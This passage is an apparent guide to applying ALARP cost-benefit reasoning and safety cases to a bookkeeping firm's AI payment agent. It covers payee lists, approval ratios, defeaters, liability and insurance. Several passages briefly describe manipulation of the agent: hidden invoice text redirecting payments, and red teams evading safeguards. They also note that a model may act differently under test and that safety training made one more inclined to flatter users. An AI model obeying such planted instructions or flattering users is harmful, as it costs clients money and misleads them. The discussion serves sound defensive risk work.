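A promise to refund clients changes the result. If the firm immediately repaid every theft in full, most of the prevented loss would be a saving for the firm, so it would count once instead of ten times. The firm can use this argument only for losses it could certainly repay.

### What may count as cost

A duty-holder may count the cost of buying, installing, running and maintaining a measure, and of training people to use it. It may also count lost profit. If a power station has to shut down to fit a safety device, the operator can include the income it loses. If the station was going to shut anyway and the work only extends the outage, ONR accepts only the cost of the extension.

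The comparison excludes costs that fall on other people. If a check delays payments, for example, the firm does not count a supplier's inconvenience as a cost. Under HSE's withdrawn circular, however, the firm subtracts any new risk to others from the measure's benefit, so it could not simply ignore late wages if the check often caused them.

HSE also excludes the extra cost of "deluxe" measures where standard ones would do. It does not expect a duty-holder to subtract gains in reputation from the cost, or savings on insurance premiums unless the insurer ties the discount to the measure.

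The firm has to spread one-off costs over the measure's working life. A control that costs £60,000 to build and £10,000 a year to run costs £30,000 a year if the firm assumes it will last three years, but £70,000 if it assumes one. UKOPA typically assumes 40 years for a pipeline. An agent's controls will probably need replacing much sooner, but the firm should have a reason for the lifetime it chooses.

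### The bookkeeping firm's calculation

Clients would lose £60,000 a year from 600 attempts to manipulate the agent as first designed. This figure and the costs and percentages that follow are assumptions.

The first measure is a list of approved payees. The payment system blocks payments to anyone not on the list, and the agent cannot edit the list. Suppose this measure costs £30,000 a year and prevents 90% of the losses.

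£60,000 × 0.9 = £54,000 prevented

£30,000 ÷ £54,000 = 0.56

The list saves more than it costs, so the firm has to adopt it whichever disproportion factor it uses. Even if the ratio of cost to savings were much worse, the firm could not run the agent as first designed, because the risk without the list is intolerable. The list cuts expected losses to £6,000 a year, or 0.12 thefts, and cuts the risk per client from 1 in 333 to 1 in 3,333.

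The second measure is to have a person approve every payment. Checking 20,000 payments a year for half an hour each, at £25 an hour, costs £250,000. Suppose the approver catches 80% of the frauds that get past the list.

£6,000 × 0.8 = £4,800 prevented

£250,000 ÷ £4,800 = 52

The firm may refuse this measure because 52 is far above 10. The 80% figure also favors the measure, given that Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

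The order of the two measures affects the result. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) explains that an expensive measure may be reasonably practicable by itself but not after a cheaper one is in place. Without the list, approval would prevent £48,000 of losses, and the firm would have to adopt it at a ratio of 5.2. The list should come first because it prevents more loss for less money and does not rely on anyone noticing a fraud.

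The firm gets the same answer if it starts with both measures and considers dropping each in turn. Dropping the list would save £30,000 and add £10,800 of losses, a ratio of 2.8, so the firm has to keep it. Dropping approval would save £250,000 and add only £4,800 of losses, a ratio of about 52.

HSE's withdrawn circular could lead to a different answer, because it told inspectors to judge every option and combination against the same baseline. Compared with the original design, the two measures together cost £280,000 and prevent £58,800 of harm, a ratio of 4.8, so an inspector might have required both. But the combined ratio hides the poor value of approval, because the payee list is good value. The original design is also a poor baseline, since the firm could never accept its risk. HSE's 2001 document allows a comparison to start from existing good practice where the present situation is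 unsuitable, and a payee list enforced by ordinary software counts as good practice. The firm should still record both ratios, because a reviewer may disagree about the baseline.

After rejecting a check on every payment, the firm still has to consider checking some of them. Suppose 500 of the 20,000 payments are above £10,000. Checking only those, at the same half-hour each, would cost £6,250. Every theft in the example takes £50,000, so the check would catch the same 80%, and the firm should adopt it because its ratio is 1.3. But thieves could keep each payment just below £10,000, as they could with the £500 threshold, so the firm should keep 1 in 3,333 as its estimate until it has tested the check.

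### Changing the assumptions

HSE's checklist warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, so a ratio less than 3 times the disproportion factor is not compelling. The ratio of 52 passes this test, because a threefold error would reduce it only to 17, which is still above the disproportion factor. Two such errors in the same direction would reduce it to 5.8, and approval would then be required.

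The number of attacks is the least certain input. With the list in place, each attempt costs clients £10 on average, and approval would prevent £8 of that. Approval of every payment becomes a requirement when there are more attempts per year than

£250,000 ÷ (£8 × 10) = 3,125 at a factor of 10

£250,000 ÷ (£8 × 3) = 10,417 at a factor of 3

The agent reaches the firm's upper limit sooner. With the list, 0.02% of attempts succeed. The limit allows 0.4 losses a year, so the agent exceeds it when there are more than 2,000 attempts a year.

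| Attempts a year | Losses a year with the list | Risk per client | Ratio for approving every payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.012 | 1 in 33,333 | 521 |
| 600 | 0.12 | 1 in 3,333 | 52 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 16 |
| 3,125 | 0.625 | 1 in 640 | 10 |
| 10,417 | 2.1 | 1 in 192 | 3 |

Between 2,000 and 3,125 attempts, the cost of approval is still grossly disproportionate at a factor of 10, but the agent's risk is intolerable. The firm would have to find another measure, pay for approval anyway, or stop using the agent. The choice between 3 and 10 therefore matters less than it first appears, because the firm has to act at 2,000 attempts under either factor. If attackers became more skilful, the risk would reach the limit after fewer attempts. For example, 600 attempts would be enough if the original success rate rose from 0.2% to 0.67%.

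The payee list may also prevent less than 90% of losses if thieves start taking over approved suppliers' email accounts and changing their bank details. If it prevented only half, the firm would expect 0.6 losses a year, or 1 in 667 per client, which is above the limit. The ratio for approval would fall to 10.4. In one of UKOPA's invented pipeline examples, the ratio for laying protective slabs is 10.1. The guide treats this as borderline and advises the operator to review every assumption before refusing. The bookkeeping firm should do the same, starting with whether its list blocks a payment when a supplier's account number has been changed.

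### How firms can abuse the test

Engineers call it reverse ALARP when a firm uses the test to justify giving up protection it already has. Typically, an operator argues that repairing a broken safety device is not worthwhile because the plant will soon close. Oil & Gas UK rejects this argument because the original decision to install the device shows that it was good practice. An operator may remove a device if the hazard has gone, such as when a platform no longer holds enough flammable material to need its water sprays.

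The bookkeeping firm could make this mistake by arguing, after a quiet year, that the £30,000 payee list had prevented nothing, when the list may be why the year was quiet. The same rule could also count against the firm's decision not to require human approval. If a manager already approves every payment the clerks prepare, dropping that approval for the agent would remove an existing protection, and the ratio of 52 would not justify doing so.

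Splitting a measure can make each part look like poor value. A payee list does little if the agent can edit it, and a lock on the list is useless without the list, so a firm that assessed them separately could reject both. A firm could also compare a measure's full cost with only part of its benefit. If a £30,000 list prevents £54,000 of losses spread evenly over 20 kinds of fraud, each kind accounts for £2,700, and the list appears to cost about 11 times its benefit when assessed against only one kind. The 61508 Association warns against this using the example of an evacuation alarm, whose benefit an analyst should assess across every emergency in which people would need it.

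A firm can easily overstate costs because it usually supplies the figures. It might price an elaborate approval system when a simple one would do, or count delayed income as lost. HSE's checklist says that oil left in the ground during safety work is not lost production, because the company can extract it later. Similarly, the firm still earns its fee if it pays a bill a day late.

Understating the cost can also mislead, so the firm has to use the cost and success rate of the same check. A three-minute glance at each payment would cost only £25,000 a year, but it is unlikely to catch as much fraud as a half-hour check. The ratio would be 5.2 if the glance caught 80% of frauds, and 31 if it caught 13.6%.

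The largest distortion comes from counting the agent's whole profit against a small restriction. Suppose the agent saves the firm £300,000 a year, and the bank could cap payments to newly changed accounts at £5,000. The cap would prevent £5,400 of the remaining losses and send a few payments to a clerk, at a cost of £6,000, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 1.1. If the firm claimed that the restriction made the agent pointless and counted the full £300,000, the ratio would be 56. The firm can legitimately count any profit the restriction removes, but that would be the whole £300,000 only if it had to give up the agent.

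### When to stop calculating

ONR treats the gross disproportion test as mainly qualitative and does not expect a cost-benefit analysis for most decisions. For example, the bookkeeping firm does not need such an analysis to withdraw the agent's access to payroll files.

The firm should stop relying on the ratio when plausible assumptions could put it either above or below the disproportion factor. If the firm can only estimate that there will be between 60 and 6,000 attempts a year, the ratio for approving every payment could be anywhere from 521 down to 5.2. Choosing a middle value would conceal the uncertainty. The firm should also abandon the calculation if it can't put a credible price on the harm, or if one loss would ruin the victim.

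Oil & Gas UK, like HSE, recommends precaution in such cases, replacing uncertain estimates with cautious assumptions. It suggests this for new and unproven technology, untested data and disagreement among experts, all of which apply to payment agents. A company may then have to adopt a measure whose cost looks grossly disproportionate, because it cannot show with enough certainty that leaving the measure out is safe.

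Sometimes the size of the possible harm is enough to decide whether to adopt a measure. If engineers can build a plant to withstand the strongest possible explosion, they do not need to know how often explosions happen. Similarly, if the bank can absorb the largest loss its payment limit allows, it does not need to know how often the agent will be manipulated.

A qualitative argument still has to give reasons for rejecting each measure. To justify not having a person approve every payment, the firm could argue that approvers lose concentration over thousands of genuine bills, that the payee list and the bank's cap work even when an approver would miss the fraud, and that a person already checks the largest payments. A critic could test each reason without first agreeing on how many criminals will write to the firm.

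## Writing and challenging the safety case

The bookkeeping firm now has limits, test results, a set of measures and reasons for rejecting others. Whoever approves the agent needs to see how these fit together, which is the purpose of a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

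Safety cases developed in response to disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire in 1957, the Flixborough explosion in 1974 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and offshore oil and gas followed after Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated the offshore industry for HSE in the 1990s, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in the technology. A regulator who wrote detailed rules for AI agents would have the same trouble, probably within months.

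### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot edit the list of approved payees". Evidence is a record of something people observed, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, and why smaller claims together support a larger one. Together they form a tree, often drawn by engineers as a diagram, with the top claim at the root and evidence at the ends of the branches.

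Gaps between the smaller claims and the larger one are often easy to miss. If the firm shows that thieves cannot succeed with a false invoice or a false change of bank details, it has not shown that they cannot steal, because there may be another method. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend writing each step so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. The firm would have to add a "side claim" that its list of methods is complete, and find evidence for that too.

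Hawkins also recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument covers what prevents the harm, such as the bank's payment limit. Confidence arguments give reasons to trust the evidence, such as the skill of the person who tested the limit. Operational arguments cover what people must keep doing, such as phoning suppliers. When writers mix the three, readers struggle to find the argument about risk.

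### A short case for the bookkeeping agent

The firm's top claim might read: "In the first six months of 2027, while the agent pays suppliers' bills for 400 clients, the defined attacker cannot take more than £50,000 from any client or £250,000 in total." The defined attacker, the firm's design basis threat, controls one supplier's email account and has one employee's help but cannot break into the bank. This narrow claim is much easier to test than "the agent is safe". It covers only theft, so the firm needs a separate claim for leaks of payroll data.

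| Sub-claim | Why it supports the top claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: the agent can pay only accounts on the approved list and cannot edit the list | An attacker who fools the agent gains only the agent's powers | Permission settings, and failed attempts by testers to exceed them |
| Measures: an employee telephones suppliers before changing their details, and the bank sends no more than £5,000 a year from any client to unfamiliar accounts | The limit holds even if the telephone check fails | Call records, the bank's written confirmation, and test payments on either side of the limit |
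| Testing: skilled testers playing the defined attacker could not exceed the limits | The controls work together in a copy of the live system | A record of every attempt, with the model version and settings |
| Monitoring: the firm will notice a broken control within one working day | The firm can stop payments before losses build up | Alerts, and the results of practice drills |

To show that the risk is also ALARP, the firm should attach its reasons for rejecting further measures, such as having a person approve every payment.

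### Attacking the case

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, which contradict a claim, from undercutting ones, which break the link between a claim and its evidence.

Simple arithmetic rebuts this first draft. The bank's limit protects each client, but

400 × £5,000 = £2 million

which is eight times the total that the top claim allows. A trick that worked on every client could therefore break the claim without breaking any bank limit. The draft leaves out the combined limit of £250,000 on unchecked payments to unfamiliar accounts, so the firm has to add it.

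Other defeaters take more imagination.

| Defeater | What it damages | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The testers used hidden commands but hardly any plain lies | The testing evidence, which no longer represents the attacker | Test again with plain lies |
| The model's maker released a new version after the tests | The testing evidence, which describes a different system | Test the new version |
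| The firm connected the agent to a folder that suppliers can write to | The side claim that the firm has listed every method of attack | Work out the new scenarios before connecting it |
| A dishonest employee records a telephone call that never took place | The claim about measures | Have a second employee confirm each change |
| A genuine supplier sends a false bill for £60,000 | Nothing in the case, because this supplier is not the defined attacker | Limit what each supplier can receive, or state openly that the case excludes dishonest suppliers |

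The dishonest supplier is the most troubling defeater because the bank treats the supplier's account as familiar, so the bank's limit does not apply. The client could lose £60,000 and the top claim would still be true. Whoever defined the attacker, ideally the firm's insurer or bank, should decide whether to widen the definition to include dishonest suppliers.

Changing the model can weaken a safety case more than it seems to. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who thoroughly checked a testing tool, but against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed, those checks don't cover the changed parts, and Bloomfield and Rushby give them no weight without further evidence. The firm's attack results from before the model changed have the same weakness, but its evidence about the bank's limit still holds.

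The firm should look for defeaters while it writes the safety case, when it can still change the design. Hawkins has the writer pause after each level of the argument and challenge it, then respond in one of five ways: refute the challenge, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or monitor for the problem. In his insulin pump example, one challenge is that users might modify the device. Tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof refute this. Another challenge is that some patients are allergic to the pump's materials, which succeeds because they are and nobody had listed this hazard.

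Hawkins records failed challenges as well as successful ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that reason and how serious the defeater would be if it were true. Suppose the firm dismisses an attack through its accounting software because the software has no link to the bank. If someone adds a link next year, the firm can see from the record that the dismissal no longer holds.

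Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, arguing for the opposite of the top claim. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For the firm, a tester could try to prove that the defined attacker can take more than £50,000 from a client. A language model might suggest ideas, but people still have to judge them. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which model-written material for such cases was "relatively good" but not enough to certify a critical system without human involvement.

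### How much confidence the case deserves

Confidence in a claim is different from the risk it describes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 deserves 95% confidence, whatever the forecast is. Similarly, the firm might claim that a client's yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 but be only 60% confident in that claim.

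If a top claim depends on several independent sub-claims all being true, confidence in it is the product of the confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues applied this to a small part of a case about AI and cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that rested on seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgements about the future.

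This is a good reason for the firm to rest its case on payment limits and not on a low attack success rate. Suppose it instead claimed that thefts would stay below 0.4 a year because only 1 attempt in 1,500 succeeds. It would have to show that the tests were representative, that the measured rate was right, that the model would not change, that criminals would not find a better method, and that attempts would stay below 600 a year. With 90% confidence in each of the five,

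0.9⁵ = 59%

The claim about the size of losses needs the bank to enforce its limits, the agent to be unable to alter them, and the firm to have found every way round them. With 99% confidence in each of the three,

0.99³ = 97%

The percentages are assumptions, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence is real. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of its weight is

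[P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)] ÷ [P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false)]

which is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for worthless evidence. Suppose 60 test attacks all fail. This has a 96% chance of happening if the success rate is 1 in 1,500, but still an 89% chance if the rate is three times too high, at 0.2%. The weight is only 0.04. Now suppose the bank refuses a test payment above its limit. If this has a 99% chance of happening when the limit works and a 1% chance when it doesn't, the weight is 0.98.

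The argument from payment limits has its own weaknesses. Someone at the firm could raise a limit, and finding every way round the limits may be harder than 99% confidence implies. Thieves could also take £5,000 from each of 50 clients without making the top claim false. The firm still needs attack tests to judge these smaller losses, but the top claim does not depend on attacks having a low success rate.

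Numerical confidence can look more rigorous than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods of calculating it and found that all could give implausible results. A simpler method is to count resolved defeaters, so a case with five of its six defeaters resolved scores 5|6. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A firm could therefore improve its score by resolving trivial defeaters while leaving the important one unresolved. The firm would do better to use rough percentages to find the weakest part of its case, then describe that part in words to the decision-maker.

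### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. In *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review of the aircraft quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the manufacturer wrote the case, that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and that officials signed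 it off during a slide presentation. The case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

Lord Cullen had found faults like those in the Nimrod safety case when he examined railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove crash. They included needless detail, reliance on outside consultants, and audits that checked paperwork instead of actual practice. Haddon-Cave recommended short cases that organisations write themselves, with a major role for the people who operate the equipment. At the bookkeeping firm, those people are the clerks who know which suppliers send odd invoices. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

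### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blames the method as well as the people who used it badly. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that people can always find an argument for a system's safety, even when the system is dangerous. People who set out to prove a system is safe will notice and favour evidence that supports their conclusion, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would not certify a system on such an argument. In *NYTimes* (2014), a post to an engineers' mailing list, she argued that a required process avoids the bias because developers do not choose which information to give the regulator.

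The bookkeeping firm is clearly open to this bias, since it wants the savings, picks the testers and writes the case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism, though they reject the premise that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

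Leveson's use of the Nimrod accident is less convincing. She states in her slides that the inquiry placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, listed the bad safety case as one of seven factors, alongside design flaws dating from the 1960s and funding cuts. He also found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, and in 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable".

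Wilkinson replied that detailed rules have the same problem, because they too rest on the assumption that anyone who follows them will be safe. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* adds that when engineers certify a system against a standard, the safety argument behind the standard stays unstated, so a gap in it can go unnoticed. Wilkinson also disputed the statement in Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, that industries such as offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. He found no source for it and no support in North Sea data. Wilkinson had helped to develop the offshore system, so he was not a neutral judge. He agreed with Leveson that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases prevent them.

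His main answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator that challenges each case. No regulator does this for a bookkeeping agent, so the firm would have to ask its insurer, bank or a large client to do it. Independence alone may not be enough. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. The firm should also give its challenger the power to delay approval.

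Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to answer the same criticism. They make the search for defeaters part of writing the case, and require the writer to consider all identified doubts and consciously accept any that remain. In 2020 they reported some success in training and research projects, but had yet to evaluate the method in industry.

The firm can use Leveson's fixed process to find the harm scenarios, which makes it harder to leave out awkward ones, and then use a safety case to show how the controls deal with each. Her criticism is a stronger argument against treating a finished case as proof than against writing one.

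### Safety cases for frontier AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI grew quickly in 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included them in their safety frameworks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse risk: an inability case, based on the model lacking the skill to cause the harm, and a control case, based on safeguards preventing it. The bookkeeping agent can move money, so the firm needs a control case.

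The closest published model for the firm's safety case is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It describes an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team to get forbidden requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. A mathematical model then uses that time to estimate the expected harm, on the assumption that many novices will give up if evading the safeguards takes too long.

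Clymer and colleagues state the assumptions behind this estimate as separate claims, which makes them easy to challenge. They assume that the requests represent what real attackers would ask, that the red team is more competent than the average novice, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The developer also commits to correcting any rise in risk within a fixed time, provisionally set at one month. The developer must then show that the risk would stay below the limit for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

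The firm can adopt this last requirement. If its case rested on a low success rate, a new trick could empty many accounts before anyone responded. The combined payment limit would cap how much money the same trick could move to unfamiliar accounts. Other parts of the example fit the firm less well, because the attackers Clymer and colleagues describe are users whose accounts the developer can ban, while the firm's attackers may be skilled criminals who need only an email address.

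In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, objected that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers develop the case from the start of design until the system is retired, whereas AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development rather than because they pass tests without crashing.

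The criticism applies only partly to Clymer and colleagues, because the developer they describe keeps testing and repairing the safeguards after release. But they start from a finished model. A deployer also has to start from a finished model, though it still designs the system around it. The bookkeeping firm can begin its case before it grants the agent any permissions, and use the defeaters to shape the design.

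Feakins and colleagues also say that in a safety case, developers should document everything they did about the risk that remains after eliminating or reducing each hazard. The risk owner then uses the gross disproportion test to decide whether to accept that risk or reduce it further. In their example, a developer cannot remove all information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds a second kind of safety training. The risk owner may then accept a side effect of the training, which is that the model is more inclined to flatter its users.

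The example is a useful record of steps but a weak guide to a decision, because it doesn't estimate how much weapons risk remains and the risk that the owner accepts at the end is a side effect. Feakins and colleagues are also unclear about who decides how much residual risk to tolerate. In one passage regulators, users and developers decide, and in another the risk owner does. This matters to the bookkeeping firm's clients, who would bear the losses. The firm's case should therefore state the largest loss that remains possible, who accepted it, and whether the clients agreed.

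Methods developed for accidents may also need changes for a system under attack. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and Bloomfield and Rushby saw existing methods "floundering" on security problems and machine learning. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies a related difficulty: traditional cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failures. Its reusable templates for AI could save a small firm time, but Haddon-Cave warned that cases written to a repetitive format tend to become secretarial exercises, so the firm should still challenge a borrowed template with its own defeaters.

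### When the model's maker withholds evidence

A deployer rarely sees how the developer trained a model, all the tests it ran or all the changes it made later. Published attack success rates provide only part of this information. The bookkeeping firm can still make definite claims about what it controls, such as the agent's permissions, the payment limits and its own dated tests. It can also cite the developer's figures, attributed to the developer, for the version and safeguards tested. It cannot claim that the model resists manipulation in general, or that next month's version will behave like this one.

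Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to mark gaps in an unfinished argument. Where a step lacks support, the writer adds a side claim that amounts to "something missing here" and leaves it without evidence, so that readers can see the gap. The firm could add the unsupported claim "the model has not become easier to manipulate since our tests", and should then check whether the top claim depends on it. A case based on the payment limits does not depend on that claim, but a case based on a low rate of successful manipulation does, and it fails unless the model's maker helps to support the claim.

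If the top claim depends on missing evidence, the firm can ask the maker to share it in confidence or let an outside expert inspect it. A refusal would not prove that the model is unsafe, but the maker's good reputation cannot replace the evidence. The firm would then have to reduce the agent's authority until it could defend the top claim even if an attacker controlled the model.

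## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing the agent

Once the firm can defend its safety case, someone has to accept the remaining risk or refuse it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this person the risk owner, who is personally responsible for managing a particular risk. The framework, written for companies that develop frontier models, adds a board that oversees senior managers' risk decisions and auditors who can challenge those decisions without pressure from colleagues.

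A bookkeeping firm with five staff can do a smaller version of this. The risk owner should be the partner who answers to clients for their money, not the manager who proposed the agent. The partner must be free to refuse approval, which is difficult if the firm has already announced a launch date or dismissed its clerks. The partner also shares in the savings, so someone who gains nothing from the launch should advise them. The outsider who challenged the safety case could do this, and the firm should record the advice even if the partner rejects it.

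Larger companies often leave the decision to approve an agent to their IT departments. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 501 IT and security leaders at American companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. Among companies using agents, 78% have IT approve them, 6% have the security team lead approval, and 30% have agents that can reach finance or payment systems. The survey was commissioned by IRONSCALES, an email security company that benefits from alarm about agents. The survey collected no data on financial losses, so it cannot show whether companies with other approval arrangements lose less.

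### The approval record

The record should let a stranger work out what the partner accepted and when the approval ends.

| Entry | What the firm would write |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may pay suppliers' bills for 400 clients until 30 June 2027 |
| People | The partner who accepted the risk, the adviser, any advice the partner rejected, and who may stop the agent |
| System | The model version, standing instructions, tools, filters, permissions and payment limits |
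| Remaining risk | 0.12 thefts a year expected, the largest possible losses, and which clients agreed to them |
| Assumptions | 600 attempts a year, of which 0.02% succeed once the payee list is in place |
| Refused measures | Human approval of every payment, with its ratio of 52 and the disproportion factor of 10 |
| Early lapse | The events that end the approval before June |
| Fallback | How the firm will pay bills without the agent |

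The approval expires after six months, the period that the firm's safety case covers. The agent then stops unless the partner signs again. Without an expiry date, it would keep running on increasingly old evidence if nobody acted.

### Who answers in law

*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, on risk management, requires the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to reduce risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It gives no figure for acceptable risk. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised the European Commission's original proposal as unworkable and argued for adding reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations. The final article still has no explicit test of cost.

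The bookkeeping firm falls outside this duty. The duty covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does not directly cover stolen money. It also falls on providers, and it does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, lawmakers postponed the original dates mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

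*Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not list bookkeeping or bill payment, but it does list evaluating employees' performance. A client might ask the firm's agent to do this, since it already reads payroll files. The Act can apply to a British firm if people in the EU use the agent's output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* will require deployers of high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These rules are sensible for a payment agent too, although the EU AI Act does not require them for one.

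British health and safety law already applies wherever an agent can injure someone, for example by controlling warehouse machinery, and the deployer must keep that risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE (2026) noted in the minutes of its January board meeting that duty-holders must identify and manage workplace risks, including those from AI.

After a theft, a client would rely mainly on claims in contract and negligence. English law requires a firm that sells a service to use reasonable care and skill, and in negligence a court would similarly ask what a competent bookkeeper would have done. The client has to prove that the firm fell short of that standard. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, but less so against a professional who took responsibility for the client's affairs. The approval record could help the firm show that it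 took care, or help the client show which warnings the firm ignored.

A client may be able to recover the money from its bank instead, but the rules are unclear. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which a very small business uses an agent to settle invoices below £1,000. Hidden text in one invoice makes the agent pay a fraudster. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but the bank could argue that the business authorised this one by giving the agent power to pay. A separate scheme reimburses consumers, charities and microenterprises that a fraudster has deceived into paying, but its rules do not specify what happens when the fraudster deceives only the agent. The D&O Diary, a blog on liability insurance, adds that victims lose this protection if they were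 grossly negligent.

RUSI distinguishes between permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details and wider discretion to choose recipients. The firm should ask each client to sign only the narrower permission. If a thief diverts a payment to a new account, the client then has a better argument that it never consented.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a discussion draft from members of the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Neither this draft nor the other two major proposals on frontier AI are law, so a deployer cannot count on passing a loss to the model's maker.

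The table shows where ALARP is a legal duty and where the firm would be using it by choice.

| Harm or system | Main rule in December 2026 | Role of ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| An agent at work in Great Britain can injure someone | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Binding |
| A thief takes a client's money | Contract, negligence and payment rules | A useful way to show reasonable care |
| The agent leaks payroll data | The UK GDPR's security duty | A useful way to choose security measures |
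| A provider sells a high-risk system in the EU | AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A partial guide, since the Act has no gross disproportion test |

### What insurers will pay for

Insurers used to pay for losses involving AI under ordinary policies that did not mention it, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusions matter most to deployers whose agents could hurt someone or damage property. A bookkeeping firm that loses clients' money to a thief would look first to its cyber or crime insurance instead.

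Reports about the wider market seem to conflict. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, quotes a warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording. The type of insurance may explain the difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that general and management liability insurers are moving towards exclusions, while leading cyber insurers are adding explicit cover.

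Explicit cover can still be small. Infosecurity Magazine describes a $5 million cyber programme that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. In an example from Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026), a company must lose $1 million before it can collect up to $100,000 for a fraudulent transfer. Cyber insurers set such terms because they often expect the company's crime insurer to pay first. But crime policies may not cover payments the company was tricked into making, according to an article in the National Law Review.

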